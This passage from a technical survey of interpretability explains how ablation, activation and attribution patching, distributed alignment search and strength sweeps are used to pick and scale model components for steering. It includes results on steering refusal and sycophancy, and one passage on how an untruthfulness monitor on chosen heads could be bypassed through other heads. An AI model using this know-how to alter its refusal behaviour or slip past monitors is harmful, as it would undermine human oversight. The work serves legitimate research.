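| Zero ablation | h − Ph | The model needs this component | n + 1 forward |
| Mean ablation | h − Ph + Pm | The model needs the way this component varies | n + 1 forward, plus runs to find m |
| Activation patching | h − Ph + Pg | The component carries a difference between the two inputs | n + 2 forward |
| Attribution patching | None (a gradient estimates the effect of patching) | The same as patching, if the response is close to a straight line | 2 forward and 1 backward |

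A forward run computes the output from the input, and a backward run computes gradients, the rates at which M changes as each activation changes. Measuring the 1,024 heads of LLaMA2-7B-Chat on 50 prompts takes 51,250 forward runs with zero ablation, but 100 forward runs and 50 backward runs with attribution patching. For the model's roughly 350,000 neurons, zero ablation would take about 17.5 million runs, while attribution patching would take the same number as for the heads.

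#### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation is scaling with s = 0, and mean ablation is centred scaling with s = 0. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, suggests zero ablation when no contrasting input is available. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between the two methods by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt and later layers rely on that vector, zero ablation could do great damage even though the head carries little information about any particular prompt.

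Like zero ablation, mean ablation can produce activations that never occur in the model's ordinary use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this objection as a reason to replace activations with those from another real input instead.

Zero ablation may not remove the signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts every replacement value on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, so the neutral value is 5. Setting the neuron to zero on a true statement moves it to −5 on the scale, far beyond its usual value for a false one. On a false statement, zero lies at +5, so zeroing the neuron makes the signal for "false" five times as strong instead of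 removing it.

A large drop can also come from general damage to the model. Intervening on the top five heads that Huang selected on one half of the copying data lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average in the other half. The drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The effect was therefore real, but not clearly specific to copying. The evidence that it was larger on copying than on arithmetic was only suggestive at first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

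#### Activation patching

Activation patching isolates the effect of a particular difference between two prompts. If ablating a component changes the model's answer to "The Colosseum is in", the component might handle English, landmarks or locations. Copying in an activation from "The Louvre is in" instead changes only the landmark and keeps the language and type of question the same. Patching from an Italian version of the first prompt would locate the components that handle language.

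Patching a component's activations from the contrasting prompt into the original shows whether the component is necessary for the original behaviour, and patching in the other direction shows whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. The second is usually closer to the goal of steering, which is to produce a behaviour where it is missing.

Patching a subspace that was fitted to produce a large effect carries an extra risk, because the patch can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Patching a whole activation doesn't add this risk because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, it involves no fitting.

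#### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces thousands of separate experiments with one gradient. Its estimate of the change in M is

∇M · P(g − h)

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the activation. The same gradient gives a quick estimate for scaling. Moving the factor from 1 to s changes M by about (s − 1)∇M · Ph. This formula always predicts that doubling a component has the opposite effect to removing it, and of the same size. Both predictions can fail, because the formula treats the rest of the model as a straight line.

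In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the errors on the five components with the largest true effects and divided that average by the range of true effects. The result ran from 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task to 68.7% for Pythia-410M on factual questions. In GPT-2, the estimate for one head was less than a quarter of its true effect, so it ranked 27th instead of 7th.

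The errors come mostly from how the layers after the component respond. For example, when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could redirect the attention. Estimates can also be wrong when a component has two effects that cancel in the gradient but not in a real intervention. *AtP* (2024) gives fixes for both problems. Estimates can also be too large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates for connections between components were about twice the true effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them.

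Zhang and Wang's correction adds a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the gradient changes. It takes about one more backward run per component. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first estimate gives a warning score, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. On one GPT-2 task, correcting only the components with high scores gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute. A simpler approach is to shortlist components with attribution patching and then run actual activation patching on them.

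### Redundant components

Testing one component at a time can miss components that do the same job. Suppose two units, A and B, each have the value 1, and a later layer gives the answer at strength min(1, A + B). Setting just one of the units to 0 leaves the strength at 1, because the other is enough.

| Change | A | B | Strength of answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
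| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Double A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both units rank last when ablated one at a time, though together they are responsible for the whole answer. The difference between the joint drop and the sum of the single drops, here 1 − (0 + 0) = 1, measures how much the units interact. If the answer needed both units, so that its strength was min(A, B), removing either one would cause a drop of 1, and the single drops would add up to 2, twice the joint drop.

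Patching in the other direction solves the first problem. Starting from an input where A = B = 0, restoring either unit brings back the full answer. Likewise, the gradient is zero when both units are on, but 1 for each unit when both are off. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that removal finds all the parts when the model needs every one of them, while restoration finds them all when any one is enough.

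*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from GPT-2 small. Three heads help the model choose Mary in sentences like the one about the milk. Removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

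Testing every pair of heads takes a lot of compute, since a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and testing pairs may not be enough. Gong and colleagues first remove a known set of heads, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. This takes about two runs per candidate. The method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation, but it requires already knowing the main heads.

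Models often compensate for an ablated component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes later attention layers taking over when an earlier one is ablated, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same tendency across ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy. So if ablating a single component has little effect, that is weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

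In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that accounted for over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. Other components constantly counteracted those neurons, in proportion to their signal. Ahmad and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why ablation seems to switch on a backup, since ablating the main neurons also removes the counteraction. If the proportion also holds above the normal value, amplifying the main neurons would strengthen the counteraction and cancel part of the effect. This is untested, because they weakened and reversed the signal but never amplified it.

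### Generative Causal Mediation

Most causal tests measure the effect on a single token, but steering is usually meant to change a whole response. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) extends patching to long responses, then tests whether the heads it finds are good places to steer.

The method starts with 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. In one pair, the original prompt asks the model to answer "What is time?" in prose, and the contrasting prompt asks for verse. The model writes a response to each. It then reads the prose prompt again while the program replaces one attention head's output with the output from the verse prompt. The score for that head is

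log p(verse response) − log p(prose response)

where both probabilities are for the whole response, given the prose prompt and the patched head. A high score means that the head alone makes verse more likely relative to prose. The program repeats this for every head, averages over the pairs, and selects the heads with the highest scores for steering.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared this with four other ways to choose heads: attribution patching, zero ablation (which they call knockouts), linear probes and random choice. They tested three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks: writing verse, refusing requests and giving more critical feedback. Llama-3.1-70B judged the responses. A response counted as a success only if it got the top mark for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency.

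They steered the heads in three ways. Difference-in-means steering adds the average difference between the two sets of prompts. Mean steering overwrites the head's output with a multiple of its average on the contrasting prompts. ReFT learns an edit from examples. The table gives average success over 12 head counts and 10 steering strengths. The columns for single methods average the nine published results for the three models and three tasks.

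| How they chose heads | Difference-in-means | Mean steering | ReFT | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Zero ablation | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Patching and its gradient-based approximation, which takes less compute, tied for the best results. An estimate may be accurate enough to choose attention heads even if it is too inaccurate to explain how a model works.

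Choosing heads by zero ablation worked slightly worse overall than choosing them at random, which suggests that the heads a model needs are often not the best ones to steer. But the result depends on the steering method, and heads chosen by zero ablation beat both random heads and those chosen by probes when steering used difference-in-means. They did worst with mean steering, perhaps because overwriting a head that the model relies on destroys other information in it.

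The averages also include many settings that nobody would choose. For refusal in Qwen-14B with difference-in-means, the best success rate when steering 5% of heads was 90% if the heads were chosen by patching, 68% if chosen at random and 30% if chosen by zero ablation. The best rate with a random 10% of heads was 94%. Steering every head also reached 94% at strength 1, but only 6% at strength 2. In this case, choosing heads well mainly reduced the number that needed steering.

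All these figures come from the same 50 prompt pairs as the head scores and the steering vectors. On other datasets, the best settings succeeded 10–30% of the time for critical feedback, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. None of the three methods scales a head's existing output, so the ranking may differ for scaling.

### Directions with a large downstream effect

Testing candidates one by one works for heads and neurons, but a residual stream contains infinitely many directions. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use gradients to find the directions that affect the output most. They compute

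G = JᵀFJ

where J is a matrix showing how each logit changes when each number in the activation changes. F = diag(p) − ppᵀ weights these changes by the output probabilities p, and discards any change that shifts all the logits equally. For a direction v of length 1, √(vᵀGv) measures how strongly the output responds to a small step along v. They call this the direction's capacity. In the example where later layers use only y, the capacity of x is zero.

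In real models, a few directions account for most of the capacity. The effective number of directions was typically 23 to 47, about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. Compared with random directions, those from linear probes had 38% more capacity, and those computed as the difference between two groups' averages had 90% more.

Shafran and Geva build what they call a causal probe. They average G over many examples and several output positions, then take its 128 leading eigenvectors, which are the perpendicular directions with the most capacity. They train an ordinary linear classifier, and after every training step they project its direction back into the subspace these eigenvectors span. They steer by adding the resulting direction.

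Across 50 concepts, the median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17% in Llama-3.1-8B, 23% in Mistral-7B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 118% in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe learns therefore seems to help it predict but not steer. But causal probes often did no better than the difference between averages, so the gain matters most to someone who would otherwise use an ordinary probe.

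Capacity alone doesn't guarantee the right effect. For small steps, the change in a concept's probability is the product of three factors:

capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Responsiveness measures how easily the concept's probability can move. If q is the total probability of words that express the concept, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.5 when q is 50% and about 0.1 when q is 1% or 99%. Alignment measures whether the step raises the logits of the concept's words or of unrelated words. In experiments with difference-in-means directions, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

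Scaling the component of an activation h along d by a factor s changes h by (s − 1)(dᵀh)d. The estimated effect is therefore (s − 1)dᵀh times the product of the three factors for d, so it is also close to zero when h has almost no component along d.

The best direction also depends on the prompt, so a causal ranking may not hold for prompts unlike those used to measure it. The most effective directions for the same concept in two different contexts usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction taken from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another.

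### The gap between "needed" and "worth amplifying"

A large drop in performance under ablation shows that s = 0 is worse than s = 1, but it doesn't directly measure the effect of s = 2. Suppose that later layers work best when a component has its normal size, and that performance is 1 − (s − 1)². Removing the component reduces performance from 1 to 0, so ablation puts it at the top of the ranking. But doubling it also reduces performance to 0, and any factor other than 1 makes performance worse.

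Amplifying a subspace should rarely improve a trained model's general ability to predict text. Scaling the output of a linear map is equivalent to changing its weights, and training could already have made that change. If training has reached a minimum of the error, increasing s slightly makes almost no difference to the average error on the training data, and larger changes will usually increase it.

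The argument is weaker when the goal differs from what training rewarded, or applies only to some kinds of prompt. Yu and colleagues' factor of −0.7 worked because they wanted the model to answer according to a false statement in the prompt, which training normally discourages. Removal and amplification do sometimes have opposite effects, as they did for the neurons Dai and colleagues selected in BERT.

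Saturation can also limit the benefit of amplifying a component, even one that is necessary and points the right way. Suppose that a component supplies all of a logit difference of 4 between two answers, giving the right one a probability of 98%. Removing the component reduces the probability to 50%. Doubling it raises the logit difference to 8, but this increases the probability by less than two percentage points, so the answers would hardly change.

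The more direct test is to amplify each candidate during the search, for example with s = 1.5, and rank the candidates by the change in M. This takes as many runs as zero ablation, and it also works for neurons, fitted directions and the recurrent channels of a model such as Mamba. Running both tests is more informative still, because the model may need a component that does nothing useful when amplified. Such a component is a poor target for strengthening a behaviour, though it may be a good one for suppressing it.

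## When a causal test credits the wrong subspace

If amplifying a subspace changes a model's behaviour, the subspace can influence the output, but the model may not normally use it to produce that behaviour. This distinction matters most when someone has fitted the subspace to change the output.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the best-known way to fit such a subspace. DAS starts from a guess about the steps of a computation. In one test, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The guess was that the network works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the input (A, A, B, B), the right answer is "true".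 If we replace only the network's result for the first pair with the result for a pair that doesn't match, the answer should become "false".

DAS searches for a subspace where activation patching produces the answers that the guess predicts. It uses gradient descent to rotate the subspace to make the patched outputs match those answers, while the network's weights stay fixed. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches that give the predicted answer. In this test, the best subspace reached 100% on the training pairs, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions the subspace needs.

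DAS searches so flexibly that it can find a subspace that passes the causal test even in a network that hasn't learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, which answered at chance. DAS could not raise interchange accuracy when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. With enough dimensions to search, some direction in a random network will change the output in the intended way.

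### A three-unit example

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how a direction can pass a patching test even though the model doesn't use it. Such a direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and a dormant part, which can affect the output but normally stays constant.

Their example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Unit 1 is disconnected, unit 2 is dormant, and unit 3 carries the signal. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 10 into an input of 4 changes the hidden values from (4, 0, 4) to (7, 3, 4). The output becomes 2·3 + 4 = 10, the same as if we had patched unit 3. Unit 1 determines how far the patch moves the activation, and unit 2 turns that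 movement into a change in the output.

Makelov and colleagues work this example only for patching. The extension to scaling is not theirs, but it follows directly from the scaling formula. The projection of (x, 0, x) onto the mixed direction is (x/2, x/2, 0), so scaling it by s gives

h' = (x + (s − 1)x/2, (s − 1)x/2, x)

The output is 2·(s − 1)x/2 + x = sx, the same as when we scale unit 3 by s. The table shows the results for x = 4.

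| Part to scale | Hidden values at s = 2 | Output at s = 2 | Output at s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Unit 1 | (8, 0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Unit 2 | (4, 0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Unit 3 | (4, 0, 8) | 8 | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (6, 2, 4) | 8 | 0 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (8, 0, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Running both an ablation and an amplification therefore doesn't expose the mixed direction, because it behaves like unit 3 in both.

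Makelov and colleagues also run two further checks: they remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch only what remains, and they patch the whole component that contains the direction. Suppose that units 1 and 2 form a component and unit 3 bypasses it, as the residual stream bypasses an MLP. The connected part of the mixed direction is then unit 2, and scaling it doesn't change the output. Scaling the whole component doesn't either, because it also scales the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. Doubling the mixed direction alone raises the output from 4 to 8, doubling the perpendicular direction alone lowers it from 4 to 0, and the two effects cancel.

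### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences where John gives Mary a bottle of milk. To choose Mary, the model uses a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They used DAS to search the neurons of the layer 8 MLP for one direction carrying this signal. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They also searched the residual stream after the same layer.

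Each patch came from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model choose John. In the table, a fall of 100% brings the logit difference to zero, and a larger fall means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Part to patch | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: answers flipped | Stream: fall in logit difference | Stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
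| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction fails both checks. It loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. This MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron values cannot affect the output, and a disconnected part can lie anywhere in them.

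The residual stream direction passes, although "connected" has a looser meaning there. It refers to the 192 dimensions that three later heads, which copy the name, use to determine where they attend. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything a model computes at a token position has to pass through it.

Testing on new data would not have exposed the problem, because the test prompts used different names, objects and sentence templates from the training prompts. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect. They expect the same problem in most MLPs that sit between two components communicating through the stream.

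### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They use the three-unit network to argue that the check on the connected part can reject a perfectly good direction. If all three units count as one component, the connected part of unit 3 is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

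The calculation is right, but it depends on two choices. The same method leaves the mixed direction with 40% of its effect, so it ranks the good direction below the bad one. If we instead rescale the connected part to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, both directions keep 100% of their effect. Either way, the check cannot distinguish the two directions, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The check works once we treat units 1 and 2 as a separate component. Makelov and colleagues accept that their argument relies on such boundaries, and defend them by pointing out that attention heads and MLPs usually have different functions.

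Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result matters more for steering. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can also fall by a large fraction when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves and the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three with an effect this size would together change the answer.

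When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 70% in the stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups agree that this MLP carries little of the signal, but they disagree about how to interpret a direction whose effect is real but normally unused by the model. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent structure. Under either interpretation, scaling such a direction has a real effect, but that effect is weak evidence about how the model works without intervention.

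### How training inflates the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz gave a more general account in *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026). They noticed that a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than the whole activation does. In the GPT-2 table, even the stream direction that passed the checks has a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%).

Let Δ be the patched-in activation minus the original one, and let w be the gradient of the output measure. If the later layers respond in a straight line, patching a direction d of length 1 changes the output by (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ). The average over many pairs is

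dᵀMd

where M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. This number always lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. The eigenvalues are the effects of one particular set of perpendicular directions, and their sum is the effect of patching the whole activation. A single direction can therefore beat the whole only if the remaining directions push the output back.

For one pair, the largest possible effect is

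½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

In the three-unit network with Δ = (1, 0, 1), patching all three units changes the output by 1, but patching only the best single direction changes it by ½(1 + √10) ≈ 2.08. That direction lies halfway between w and Δ.

The same bound applies to scaling if we replace Δ with (s − 1)h, but Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test scaling or any other form of steering. With x = 4, doubling all the units raises the output from 4 to 8, whereas doubling only the component along the best direction raises it to about 12.3. A search for the largest effect will therefore choose this direction over unit 3.

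DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer, so it tends to pick directions whose effect is near the upper limit. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction clearly exceeded this effect, and the direction DAS picked exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect of DAS's directions was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model.

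They then changed only the loss, penalising the squared distance from the effect of changing the entire input. Starting from the same directions, DAS ended a median of 3.0% away from that effect. This is good evidence that the excess comes from the training objective. It also explains why the excess persists on held-out data, which has the same geometry.

In six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a related problem, in which an intervention produces an unusual activation that opens a hidden pathway. It calls such changes pernicious, and calls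 a change harmless if it doesn't affect behaviour.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check with three steps:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever effect is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the whole activation has no clear positive effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

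They also recommend repeating the test with the later attention patterns frozen at their original values, to show whether the effect depends on redirecting attention. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found that patching a learned direction at the word "cherished" in a film review produced 0.86 of the effect of changing the whole review, while patching the entire activation there produced only 0.10. With attention frozen, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09.

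The check needs at most five forward passes per test pair. It measures the size of an effect, so a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the direction is right. Directions fitted without reference to the output are much less likely to show inflated effects. Inside the six models, the difference between two groups' averages usually had an effect close to that of the whole activation.

### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is located?

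The same problem arises for whole layers and attention heads. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J seemed to store 652 facts with where they could change those facts. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a prompt, restored the original activations at a few layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. To change it, they used ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP.

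Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and that adding the location results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked at least 96% of the time at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. But the location results also added little, at most 3.2 percentage points, for other editing methods and goals, including strengthening or erasing a fact the model already knew. They conclude that restoring activations shows where information travels, whereas editing shows where a change can override it.

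Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation that involves scaling directly. They approximated ROME's edits to a larger GPT-2 model with the operation

h' = h − (vᵀh)v

where v can have any length. This is the same as scaling the direction of v by s = 1 − ‖v‖². In layers 20 to 35 it closely matched ROME, but when they removed the disconnected part of v, it almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant pathway in an MLP that doesn't store the fact.

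Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small open model, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They first added difference-in-means vectors to the 16 heads whose activations best predicted truthful answers. This worked far better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

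Then they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When they trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time, five worked equally well, and none of those five had predicted truthfulness accurately.

The trained edits measure the activation along one learned direction and move it along another, so they are more flexible than ordinary scaling. The choice of head may therefore matter more for scaling, as it did when Genadi and colleagues used simple probe directions to steer against sycophancy. Wang and Veitch's result comes from one model and one dataset, but one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't establish a unique location.

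*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics and found that a single direction in the late layers determined the sign in all five models it tested. But the same intervention at those layers succeeded anywhere from 4% to 93% of the time, partly because other components wrote the same information or later layers restored the original sign.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning of AI agents with fine-tuning restricted to layers identified by a causal test. On Qwen, the restricted version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It did slightly worse at correcting failures but preserved more of the model's existing behaviour. The results varied across five model families.

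Testing a weak version of an intervention seems to predict its effect better than knowing where the relevant information is located. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast how interventions of increasing strength would work on individual facts. Knowing where a fact seemed to be located added little to the forecasts. The response to a weak intervention was much more informative, and forecasts that included it ranked a successful case above an unsuccessful one about 80% of the time in three models. This further supports amplifying candidates during the search.

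### Changing behaviour and explaining it

Someone who only wants to change a behaviour doesn't need to know where the model normally produces it. A dormant pathway is acceptable if the steering works on new prompts and has few side effects. But a direction with a large disconnected part may fail when the inputs change. In the three-unit network, suppose unit 1 becomes −x on a new kind of input while unit 3 remains x. The output is still x, so nothing looks wrong before steering. Doubling unit 3 still doubles the output, but doubling the mixed direction now makes the output zero. The checks on the connected part and the whole component warn of this kind of failure, so they are useful even to someone with no interest in explanation.

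Explaining the behaviour requires stronger evidence. To claim that the model uses a subspace, researchers must show an effect that the model itself produces at that site, which is why the comparison with the whole activation matters. To claim that the behaviour is located there, they must also show that other places don't work equally well. Otherwise, as Wang and Veitch point out, monitoring the chosen heads for untruthfulness could miss a change made through entirely different heads.

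## Setting the scaling factor by search

After a subspace passes the causal tests, the next step is to choose how strongly to scale it. The usual method is a sweep, which tries a list of factors and keeps the best one. Most published sweeps set the strength of additive steering, but the procedure is the same for scaling.

### How a sweep works

A sweep needs a grid of factors, a measure of the target behaviour, a limit on damage, and a tuning set for measuring both. A good default is to space the factors evenly on a log scale, for example 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. This covers a wide range in a few runs and puts halving and doubling the same distance from 1. Zero and negative factors don't fit on a log scale, so one has to add them separately.

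A factor applied to the residual stream after every layer compounds, so doubling a component over 32 layers takes a factor of only 2^(1/32), or about 1.02, per layer. It then makes more sense to choose evenly spaced values of the total amplification and compute s from each. After a coarse pass, a second pass can try values between the best factor and its neighbours. If the best factor is at the end of the grid, the grid needs to extend further.

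The limit on damage matters because broken output can score well on the target measure. For example, incoherent text can score well on a toxicity test. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 article, warns that steering often degrades models badly and that many papers miss or underestimate this. It recommends running small versions of popular benchmarks and checking perplexity on high-quality text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

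Researchers set this limit very differently. *Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) allows almost no loss of knowledge but a large rise in perplexity. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) accepts losing up to a fifth of the model's benchmark score. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to rate the fluency of the steered responses.

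| Sweep | Strengths | Limit on damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tallini and colleagues | 0.25 to 4 | Perplexity at most doubles, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stays at 99% or more of its unsteered value |
| Zhu and Zhu | 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 | The capability score stays at 80% or more of its unsteered value |
| Herbster and colleagues | Several, at each layer | Coherence stays at 90% or more of the level under a normal system prompt |

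In each case, the researchers choose the setting with the best target score among those within the limit. The best strength therefore depends on both the model and the limit, and two papers can report different values for the same direction even when their measurements of its effects agree.

### Why response curves rise, flatten and fall

When s is close to 1, the output changes roughly in proportion to s − 1. Further from 1, the effect levels off, partly because probabilities saturate and partly because of normalisation. The table extends the earlier example of a component that makes up 1% of an activation's squared length. It gives the sizes of the component and the rest of the activation after RMSNorm, each as a multiple of its size at s = 1.

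| Factor s | Scaled component after RMSNorm | Everything else after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 7.09 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 9.49 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 9.95 | 0.10 |

Between s = 30 and s = 100, the component grows by only 5%, while the rest of the activation shrinks by about two thirds. The rest carries the prompt's topic, the sentence's grammar and other information the model needs. The target score starts to fall when the responses become too damaged to show the behaviour.

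### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shape of these curves for additive steering in a simplified model. Each concept is a separate group of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one group. The model turns a context into a vector h and multiplies h by a matrix to get the logits, with no layers or normalisation in between. It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the usual difference in means, taken between contexts about the target concept and other contexts.

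The effect of steering depends on M(z), the average log-probability of token z in the target contexts minus its average in the others. The definitions imply that steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

For example, suppose we steer a model towards joy when it is about to choose between "happy", "ecstatic" and "table", whose M values are 1.1, 2.1 and −0.9.

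| Strength α | happy | ecstatic | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 1 | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| 2 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 88% | under 0.1% |

As α increases, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, even though the word belongs to the target concept. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the tokens the model is likely to choose. That average rises with α, so only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. The total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

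They also derive the damage, measured by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. For small α, cross-entropy rises by

½ × (average variance of M) × α²

The damage has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum error. Halving a small steering strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter, while the gain in the target behaviour falls only to about half. This favours weak steering when a weak effect is enough.

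In real transformers, a very large α provably makes the output the same for every prompt. The steering vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and normalisation then removes its length. Cross-entropy stops rising at this point because the output no longer depends on the text.

They tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and sycophancy. Individual tokens showed the bump, and cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero and flat at the extremes. The probability that a response expressed the concept, as judged by another model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve. It sometimes dropped at high strengths because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

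#### What carries over to scaling

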